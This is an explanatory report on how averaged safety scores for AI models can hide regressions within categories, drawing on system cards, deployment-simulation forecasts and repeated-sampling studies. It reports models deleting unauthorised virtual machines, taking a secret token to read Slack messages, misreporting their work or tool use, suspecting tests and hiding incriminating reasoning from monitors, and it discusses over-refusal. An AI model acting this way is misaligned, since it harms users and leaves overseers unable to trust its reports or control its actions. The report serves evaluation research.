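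An earlier update resembles the two large gains. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card compares the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of GPT-5, using finer categories. OpenAI reports higher scores in most of them, including a rise from 0.785 to 0.910 on exploitative sexual content, but the score on extremism fell from 0.933 to 0.925.

The clearest change in a single category came between GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, when the gore score fell from 0.812 to 0.604. The August gore scores are consistent with a test set of about 133 prompts, in which case failures would have risen from 25 to 53. That increase has a p-value of about 0.0003 and is significant even after Bonferroni correction. The average score correctly showed a decline, falling by 3.6 points, but the category scores were needed to see that gore accounted for 2.6 of those points.

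Gore also matters in the near-tie between GPT-5.5 Thinking and the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol. The gore score fell from 0.800 to 0.708, while the scores for extremism, sexual content involving minors and self-harm each rose by about 0.03 or 0.04. OpenAI described the GPT-5.6 models as similar to earlier Thinking models except on gore. Sol's drop could easily be chance, since the July scores are consistent with a test set of only 65 gore prompts, which would mean failures rose from 13 to 19. But the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, fell much further, to 0.600 and 0.585.

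How much the fall matters depends on the reader. In *GPT-5.6*, a review of the July card, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz does not object to gore when the user wants it, and treats the failures mainly as a possible sign that something else is wrong. With gore left out of the average, Sol scores higher than GPT-5.5 Thinking (0.962 to 0.950), and the June update scores lower than the May update (0.958 to 0.963).

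The near-tie between GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported that the newer model was generally on a par with the older one, with statistically significant improvements on nonviolent illicit activity and self-harm. In the July table, the score on nonviolent illicit behaviour rises only from 0.993 to 1.000. The category seems to have about 305 prompts, so the rise would mean two fewer failures, which is well within chance. The gain on self-harm is larger, from 0.961 to 0.987. The March result must have rested on different measurements, and OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test sets change between cards.

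### Which differences OpenAI calls significant

In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. It compared both with the June update.

| | June update | Sol (August) | Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.987 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Extremism | 0.943 | 0.906 | 0.925 |
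| Hate | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.934 | 0.932 |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | 0.974 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.939 | 0.922 | 0.966 |
| Average | 0.942 | 0.922 | 0.947 |

OpenAI found that Sol scored worse than the June update on gore and sexual content, with no statistically significant difference in the other categories. It added a safeguard outside the model to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. For Luna, the only statistically significant difference was an improvement on gore.

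The inferred sizes explain part of this verdict. The scores on sexual content fit 268 prompts, so Sol's failures rose from 8 to 23, with a p-value of about 0.01. On gore, they rose only from about 23 to 31, with a p-value of about 0.3 on Fisher's test. Luna's gain of five prompts is even less convincing. OpenAI may have had more data than the rounding suggests, compared the models prompt by prompt, or used a looser threshold.

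The threshold may be the one described in the July card. When OpenAI forecasts failure rates from real traffic, it uses Fisher's test with a p-value limit of 0.1 and no correction for multiple comparisons. By that standard, the May-to-June fall on sexual content involving minors would be significant if the category has 115 prompts.

"No significant difference" is also a weak claim when most scores change in the same direction. Sol scored below the June update in six of the eight categories, and its average was 2 points lower. A test of the total would be better at detecting a general decline like this.

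In the August card's test for users under 18, the score on eating disorders rose 17 points, from 0.635 for the June update to 0.808 for Sol, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on that test. With Fisher's test at the usual threshold, a gain that large could be non-significant only if the category had fewer than about 60 prompts. If so, a loss of the same size could also be described as "comparable".

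Two tests of the same harm can also give different results. On self-harm, Sol nearly matched the June update on the Production Benchmarks, which grade one reply in a fixed conversation. In long simulated conversations, where a program plays a troubled user and a grader checks every reply, Sol scored 0.901, down from 0.967. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, although it saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in experiments with real users. A counselling service that relied on the eight-category table would have missed the regression, even though the table includes a self-harm score.

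### The GPT-6 series

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, renames the measure "safe completion rate" and applies it to the model's actions as well as its replies. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. Astra beat Sol in all six categories of the under-18 test, most clearly on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. On prompts with images, it did worse on hate, but not significantly.

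If no category really got worse, Astra is the safer model however the categories are weighted by severity, but "on par" can include small declines that the test had too few prompts to confirm. OpenAI also checked that the improvement did not come from refusing everything. Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones.

OpenAI has kept the hard prompts in later releases, with a section on them in both *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. When OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests in September, it published new results for GPT-6 Astra on the revised versions to give later models a fair baseline.

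OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles the problem with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest with users about what it had done. A customer who hands long tasks to an agent would want to know about these omissions, but an average over all the alignment tests could easily hide them.

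### Results from an outside tester

Developers choose their own prompts, graders and categories, so readers cannot safely compare scores from different companies' cards. Gray Swan avoids this problem in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by running its own tests on models from several developers. The company says it tests each new release, publishes every result and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data.

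The tracker has reports on 78 models and covers nine risk areas, with a separate figure for each benchmark. For example, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs on ordinary tasks. Attackers had a 5.7% chance of breaking its safeguards in one attempt when they wanted help with chemical weapons, and a 6.2% chance when they wanted help with biological weapons.

Coverage is uneven, which limits comparisons between versions. Gray Swan has results for 54 models on its chemical weapons benchmark but only 20 on cheating, and its report on Gemini 4 Neon covers eight evaluations. An average of a model's available results could change from one version to the next only because Gray Swan had run different benchmarks on each. A fair comparison would use only the benchmarks run on both versions.

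### Prompts chosen because models failed

The way OpenAI selected its prompts also weakens its tables. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on 500 of 10,000 prompts, with 100 of those prompts in common. A developer builds a test from the 500 prompts on which the older model failed. The older model scores 0% on that test and the newer one scores 80%. The test omits the 400 prompts on which only the newer model fails.

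Real test sets are less extreme, because OpenAI draws on failures from more than one model and answers can vary between runs, but they are biased in the same direction. A set built from old failures is good for checking whether a developer has fixed known problems but poor for finding new ones. It tends to exaggerate gains over the models whose failures were used to build it, and it can miss regressions.

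This should matter less for the May and June updates if most of the prompts predate both. But OpenAI seems to revise the set, since the gore scores in the July card are consistent with 65 prompts and those in the August card with about 133. If some of the new prompts came from failures of the May update, May's gore score would be too low, and June's apparent gain of 3 points would be partly due to how the prompts were selected.

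The failure profiles do not show how failures are distributed in ordinary use. Gore makes up 44% of the May update's failures because OpenAI's gore prompts were hard for it, and ordinary conversations may rarely contain anything like them. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Some of its cards, including the March card for GPT-5.4 Thinking and the July card for GPT-5.6, add estimates based on ordinary conversations.

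## Failure rates in real and simulated deployment

On OpenAI's hard prompts, with all categories counted equally, graphic violence makes up 29% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's failures and sexual content 12%. In the same model's ordinary ChatGPT conversations, graphic violence makes up 5% of failures and sexual content 40%. The total variation distance between these profiles is 0.40, as large as that between the invented versions A and B, although only the prompts differ here.

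Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published the rates compared here in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They tested **deployment simulation**, which means replaying real past conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will fail after release.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with names and account details removed. Cut each one off after a message from the user.
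2. Have the new model write the next reply. One reply is enough, since longer simulated exchanges did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.
3. Search the replies with an automated tool for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a grader label every reply. If it finds 25 hateful replies in 100,000, the forecast for hate is 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

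GPT-5 Thinking did the grading, using 20 categories. Eleven cover disallowed content, such as hate or unsafe replies about self-harm. The other nine mostly cover misaligned behaviour, which means acting against what the user or developer wants, such as by inventing web search results.

Replayed conversations also give the model little reason to suspect a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the failure rates measured in that test will be too low.

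### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. The team made forecasts for each of the last three models using its predecessor's conversations. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before release and revised them afterwards because it had improved the simulation, but before anyone on the team had looked at the real outcomes.

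The most quoted result is that the simulation got the direction of change in the real failure rate right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's hard prompts. The cases come from the nine content categories that appear in both, which give 27 changes over three updates. In 13 of those changes, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation is probably a better guide than the hard prompts, but the evidence is weak. Among the 13 large changes, the simulation alone was right on five and the hard prompts alone on none (p = 0.06, exact McNemar's test). Three of the hard prompts' six errors were on extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of the 10 remaining large changes and the hard prompts on 7. Over all 27 changes, large and small, the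 simulation was right on 20 and the hard prompts on 16.

Forecast and real failure rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of category and model. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, because some failures are hundreds of times as common as others and stay that way from version to version. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

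Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against that simple alternative. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real number of failures, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66). Its forecasts were off by a smaller factor in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

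Two categories dominate the average. Lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, which the simulation predicted well with a forecast of 198. Fabricated facts rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation forecast 127. The gain on the first and the loss on the second almost cancel, so the average is a poor guide to how the method performed on either.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and real environments rather than changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulated environment, the largest error would have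 been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for later versions of the method, because engineers can fix an environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

Errors in separate categories also cancelled out in the total. For GPT-5.4, the nine forecasts in the misalignment group add up to 1,000 per 100,000, and the real rates add up to 1,133. A developer who checked only the total would find the forecast 12% too low and might trust the forecast of 1.7 for calculator hacking.

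### Real failure rates for four versions

Williams and colleagues also publish the real failure rate per 100,000 replies for each of the nine content categories. The totals and distances below are calculated from these rates. A reply that breaks two policies counts twice.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
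| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Total | 194.8 | 232.9 | 225.0 | 274.2 |
| Distance from previous profile | | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

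From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 the total fell by only 3%, but sexual content rose by two thirds and hate fell by more than half. With about 200,000 conversations per version, the change in the total is well within chance (p = 0.6). A chi-squared test of the profiles gives a p-value below one in a million, and the distance between them is 0.19, compared with about 0.06 expected from chance alone. The mix of failures clearly changed while the total stayed stable, whereas serious doubt remains about the near-tie between the May and June updates of GPT-5.5 Instant.

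It is less clear that the model caused the change. In simulation, GPT-5.2 produced disallowed sexual content at a rate of 37.8 per 100,000 when it continued conversations from the GPT-5.1 period, and apparently 100.3 when it continued conversations from its own period. If the simulation worked the same way both times, most of the rise came from the conversations. Users may have asked for more such content, or earlier replies may have made the next lapse more likely. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI changed its system prompts (standing instructions to the model) during those weeks.

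Neither the hard prompts nor the simulation predicted the shift. On the hard prompts, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 in eight of the nine categories and tied in the ninth. In simulation it did better in all nine, and the total fell by 31%. Someone deciding on the release would have expected improvement everywhere, but in deployment the total barely changed and there was much more sexual content. Of the 13 large changes, the rise in sexual content was the only one whose direction the simulation got wrong.

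### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same conversations

For the July 2026 GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 ChatGPT conversations with both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that Sol would produce about as many content violations on average as GPT-5.5. Sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while bad mental health replies, which reinforce delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, would fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. These are the clearest offsetting changes that a developer has itself reported alongside a stable average.

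The two percentage changes cancel out, but the changes in the number of failing replies do not. The rounded figures imply about 20 more failures per 100,000 replies for sexual content and about 10 fewer for mental health. If "on average" refers to the average percentage change, the total number of violations could still have risen. If it refers to the total, small declines in other categories must have offset the net increase from these two.

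Both changes met OpenAI's loose threshold for these forecasts, an uncorrected p-value below 0.1 on Fisher's test. If nothing had changed, applying this threshold to the paper's 11 content categories would produce about one false alarm per comparison, and two or more in up to 30% of comparisons. Two significant results are therefore not strong evidence of a real change by themselves.

How much of the finding would pass a stricter test depends on the number of replies. With 100,000 replies per model, sexual content failures would rise from 50 to 70, giving a p-value of about 0.08, which meets OpenAI's threshold but not the usual 0.05. With 300,000 replies per model, the p-value would be about 0.002, low enough to pass even a Bonferroni correction.

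A forecast also has to be realistic, and the evidence of realism is better for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's simulated rates of disallowed content typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.2. Comparing two simulations removes any error that affects both models equally. But OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against real traffic, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

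The harassment estimates illustrate how much figures can change between system cards. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) put GPT-5.5's rate at about 56 per 100,000 replies. In July, the forecast for Sol was 8.6, with no significant change from GPT-5.5. The estimate for GPT-5.5 must therefore have fallen several-fold between the two cards, so only comparisons within one card are safe.

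The hard prompts also gave GPT-5.5 and Sol nearly equal averages, but the decline that stood out on those prompts was in gore. Both methods therefore show a stable overall level but different changes within categories. The simulation is more relevant for most ChatGPT users because it reflects what people ask. A company that lets users write violent fiction would have more reason to look at the gore result.

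### Misaligned behaviour in ordinary chats

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.4 conversations to look for deception. It found higher rates than for GPT-5.4 in some categories and lower rates in others. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, reads the published chart as showing more replies in which the model pretends to be human or sounds too sure of itself, and far fewer that present partial work as complete or invent tool results. Mowshowitz calls the result "a wash overall" compared with the simulated rates for GPT-5.4.

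Those changes matter to different people. Overconfidence can do the most harm to someone who asks the model for medical facts, while someone who asks it to run a search needs to know whether it did.

OpenAI doubted one of the increases, the one in fabricated facts. Its software for removing personal details may cause the grader to flag facts as fabricated when they aren't, and may do so more often for one model than for the other. Mowshowitz accepts that this is possible but argues that a developer should assume the worst until it has investigated. That seems right for a release decision. But when checking whether failures really moved between categories, it is better to exclude fabricated facts. Some of the remaining rates still rise while others fall.

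The next update had a similar split between kinds of use. OpenAI forecast that in ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol would be about 30% less likely than GPT-5.5 to claim that unfinished work was complete and about 10% less likely to conceal uncertainty. In coding work by OpenAI's own staff, Sol took seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking, which stopped running processes and may have lost unsaved work. A single misalignment rate pooled over both settings would depend largely on how much of each the evaluator included.

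### Flags graded by severity

For coding agents, OpenAI takes tasks that its staff gave to Codex, its coding tool, and replays them with a new model. Agents can delete files and send messages, so the new model cannot be run on live systems. Instead, another language model simulates the tools, using a copy of the code from the time of the original task. Williams and colleagues found that a judge picked the simulated run over the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

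A monitor then gives each run a severity level from 0 to 4. Level 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Level 4 requires signs of a broader misaligned plan, and no real case has reached it.

Severity levels can show a shift that a count of severe cases misses. OpenAI found level 3 behaviour in 0.01% of runs for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, nearly always at low severity. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and acted when the user had only asked a question.

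GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at both ends of the scale. OpenAI gave the two models the same 54,218 tasks.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The drop in severe flags has a p-value of about 0.0002, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Deception, concealed uncertainty, reward hacking and leaking data were flagged less often, but searching for credentials was flagged more often. In one severe case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A company that keeps passwords within an agent's reach should therefore not rely on the halved total.

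Astra's mild flags outnumber its severe ones by more than 200 to 1. If severe flags doubled, the overall rate in an unweighted total would rise by less than 0.07 percentage points. Publishing a separate rate for each severity level makes such an increase visible. It also avoids having to decide how many mild failures, such as exaggerated progress reports, are as bad as one severe failure, such as a deleted database.

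There are two reasons to be cautious about Astra's lower count. Its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol. This does not seem to explain the drop, since Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags on tasks where neither model voiced such a suspicion. It is harder to rule out that the monitor may have missed some of Astra's failures, because the monitor relies partly on a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts.

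### What real traffic adds and what it leaves out

A count of failures in real traffic already includes how often users make each kind of request, so an evaluator needs only severity weights to estimate expected harm. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, for example, the unweighted total fell by 7.9 per 100,000 while violent wrongdoing rose by 5.2. If one case of violent wrongdoing counts as much as three failures of any other kind, the weighted total rises and GPT-5.2 is the worse model.

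Random sampling is a poor way to find rare failures, even severe ones. OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the detection limit at about one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could produce 500 failures a day. At GPT-5.2's real rate of 0.8 per 100,000, extremism would appear fewer than two times on average in 200,000 replies, too few to tell whether an update had doubled the rate.

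Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the imbalance. This would help with rare failures in familiar situations, but not if a new model can do something that users of the old one never thought to ask for, so developers still need hard prompts and people who try to break the model.

The sample also excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who do not let OpenAI train on their data. People with something to hide may prefer temporary chats, in which case the measured rates of some serious failures would be too low. The rates describe the model alone, before OpenAI's other safeguards block some of its replies.

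Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise with the same data, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tested 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in the public WildChat collection as a substitute. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. For misaligned behaviour, the error was a factor of 2.5 when the grader could read the model's private reasoning and 3.1 when it could not, though that difference could be due to chance. Outsiders usually cannot read this reasoning. Using WildChat, an evaluator would identify the better of two models 63.9% of the time.

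## Repeated sampling of individual test items

Versions A and B both failed on 5% of 200 fraud prompts. A model with that failure rate might fail every time on ten of the prompts and never on the rest. Or, because language models choose their words partly at random, it might fail one time in twenty on every prompt. Testers who send each prompt once will see about ten failures in both cases. To tell the cases apart, they have to send each prompt many times and estimate its pass probability, the chance that the model answers it acceptably.

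Xu and Wu repeatedly sampled answers to individual test items from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The items test knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, not safety, so the results are only indirect evidence of how updates change harmful answers.

### Fifty runs per item

The study's 900 items were 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and the 300 prompts of IFBench, which set exact requirements for the text a model writes. Each model answered each item 50 times with the same settings, for a total of 135,000 answers.

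An item counts as reliably better or worse if Fisher's test finds a difference, with the false discovery rate held to 5% within each comparison, and its pass rate has moved by at least 20 percentage points. Xu and Wu class an item as practically equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for its change lies between −20 and +20 points. The remaining items are undecided.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average, points | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Undecided |
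|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 18.0% |
| | Instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% |
| | Instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
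| | Instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 21.7% |

Every comparison had both reliable gains and reliable losses. In the six where the average rose, performance became reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of items. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for example, the average on instructions rose by 1.9 points, with better results on 34 prompts and worse results on 25. Statistical models that assign one ability to each version cannot represent this mixture, because they predict a change in the same direction on every item.

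The nine comparisons are not independent, because comparing GPT-5.4 directly with Sol reuses answers from the other two upgrades. That comparison does show that some changes reverse. On mathematics, 23% of items changed reliably in the first upgrade and 24% in the second, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol.

Xu and Wu also checked how many changes their procedure would report if nothing had changed. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, split them at random into two groups of 50 and reran the whole analysis. They did this 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the runs the procedure reported no changes. Controlling the false discovery rate should give roughly this result when nothing has changed, so the check mostly confirms that the procedure works as designed. When there are real changes, the same control allows about one in twenty reported changes to be false,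 or about 23 of the 457 in the study.

The reshuffling accounts only for randomness in the answers. Xu and Wu tested the three models one after another, so a change in OpenAI's service between testing periods would look like a difference between versions. They also chose tests that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, considering only those of 11 candidates where at least 35% of sampled items had a pass rate between 10% and 90% for one or more of the models. Popular tests such as GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro did not meet this threshold. On a much easier or harder test, fewer items would have room to change.

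### What a single run can show

With one run per model, the largest possible difference on an item is one pass against one failure. Fisher's exact test gives this a p-value of 1, because a single pass across the two runs must come from one model or the other, even if the models are identical. Even an item that goes from always passing to always failing needs four runs per model to bring the p-value below 0.05, and more once the evaluator corrects for testing hundreds of items. An item with an unchanged 50% chance of passing will give different results in two runs half the time.

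Even with 50 runs, a fall from 40 passes to 30, or 20 percentage points, has a p-value of about 0.05, which is not significant after the correction. Some of the undecided items have therefore probably changed.

To simulate a test that samples each item only once, Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each model and item. Their procedure then detected none of the 457 reliable changes. The raw results contained 175 flips from right to wrong, but only 87 of these were reliable losses, and eight were on items that had become reliably better. The single answers also missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses.

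Single answers are more useful for estimating an average. Across all nine comparisons combined, they give a net gain of 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 points from the full data. They can still be far off within one comparison. On instructions, they give a gain of 7.7 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, compared with 1.9 points from the full data.

### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench can score the same answer in two ways. Strict scoring checks the text exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring repeats the check after a fixed set of adjustments to surface formatting, so an answer that meets the requirement but is formatted wrongly can still pass.

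| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 62.8% | 64.6% | 60.7% |
| Loose score | 69.1% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Nearly all of the decline in the strict score came from answers that did not comply exactly with the required format. Sol had 585 fewer passes than GPT-5.5 out of 15,000 answers. Format failures rose by 581, from 771 to 1,352, while wrong answers rose by only 6. As a share of all failures, format failures rose from 15% to 23%.

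Sol's decline on mathematics came from wrong answers, which rose from 2,326 to 2,555 out of 5,000. It had no format failures on that test. An average over the two tests would combine a decline in formatting with a decline in mathematical accuracy.

The formatting loss may break a program that expects a fixed format, but a person reading the reply might not notice it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports similar problems from a small manual trial with several Claude models. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data, and Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. A database function from Sonnet 4 also passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the service changed without notice, but a single failure could equally be chance.

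### Flipped answers before language models and since

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if everything that worked before still works. Yan and colleagues applied the idea to image recognition in 2020 by counting negative flips, which are items the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found negative flips in text classifiers, and *MUSCLE* later reduced them by training a small add-on for the new model, while mostly keeping the gains in performance. All three compare one answer per item from each version. That is enough if a program always gives the same answer, but a chatbot's answers can vary between runs, so the count mixes real losses with chance variation.

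Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory, then check that accuracy has barely changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six compression methods on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong.

Damage to a model can correct about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the margin by which the model prefers its chosen answer to the next best. The margin is usually smaller when the answer is wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more often. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. On a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least a fair chance of becoming correct. Gains and losses can therefore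 nearly cancel without any improvement in the model. For this reason, *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a later compression study, treats accuracy as the weaker signal. It also counts the answers that change without compression.

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) ran each of 2,000 questions 10 times on older and newer versions of small open models. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the average score rose by 2.8 points, but while the model did reliably better on 306 questions, it did reliably worse on 254. It improved in economics, physics and psychology but got worse in law. The paper also compares Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, but it gives two conflicting counts of changed questions for that pair, 426 and 591.

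The rule for "reliably" comes from clinical psychology, where it separates patients who have improved from those whose scores only fluctuate. It divides each change by the same standard error for every question, which makes it too lenient for questions of medium difficulty. A rise from 5 passes in 10 to 7 in 10 counts as reliable, although a question whose true pass rate stayed at 50% would move at least that far about half the time. Most of Qwen's changes were much larger (the median change was nine passes in ten), so noise cannot explain them all.

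Cacioli reports that Qwen's losses did not exceed the 299 that reshuffling could produce. But the reshuffling appears to swap the labels of the two versions while keeping each question's ten runs together. This reverses the direction of some changes but removes none, so it tests whether gains outnumber losses, not whether the losses are real. Xu and Wu's version, which mixes the individual answers, is the better check for noise.

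### Applying the design to safety prompts

The closest counterpart in safety research is a study of excessive caution. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 protein-design prompts to three successive versions of Claude Opus, five times each, and took the majority result. The gap between the refusal rates on risky and harmless research was 65% smaller in Opus 4.7 than in the earlier versions, and Opus 4.7 was no better at detecting risky research. The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to this gap. Among the 19 models in the study, Grok 4.20 had the widest gap but only the seventh-highest refusal rate.

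Refusals can also move in opposite directions on harmless and harmful prompts. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed models' working memory of the conversation. At 2 bits, Yi-9B refused 85.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 2.0%, but complied with 54.9% of the harmful prompts it had previously refused. These changes would partly cancel in a single refusal rate over all the prompts. The test used one run per prompt. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that even a nearly lossless copy of a model gets a different label on several percent of prompts while its overall rate stays the same. A few changed labels are therefore weak evidence of a real change, but shifts as large as Yi-9B's are well beyond this noise.

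The amount of noise also differs between categories. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times on each of four small models, at several settings for randomness. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received different labels in different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright prompts were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed), but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. At least for that model, a single changed label on a self-harm prompt would therefore be better evidence of a real change than one on a copyright prompt. Grading adds more noise, because safety tests usually rely on a language model to label answers, whereas Xu and Wu could check theirs by fixed rules.

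Repeated runs and reshuffling would also work for safety prompts, but a minimum change of 20 points would not. If an update raised a prompt's chance of producing usable bomb instructions from zero to 10%, the prompt could not count as reliably worse, which few developers would accept. The threshold should depend on the severity of the harm and would have to be very low for the worst categories.

Fifty runs would then be too few to reliably reveal rare failures, because a prompt that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of showing no failure in 50 runs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that some requests draw a harmful reply only after 10,000 runs or more. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows that a short test can miss many failing prompts.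 With 5 runs on each of 5,694 prompts, Qwen 2.5 7B gave unsafe replies 7.50% of the time, and 771 prompts failed at least once. With 150 runs on each prompt, the rate was 7.54%, but 1,554 prompts failed at least once.

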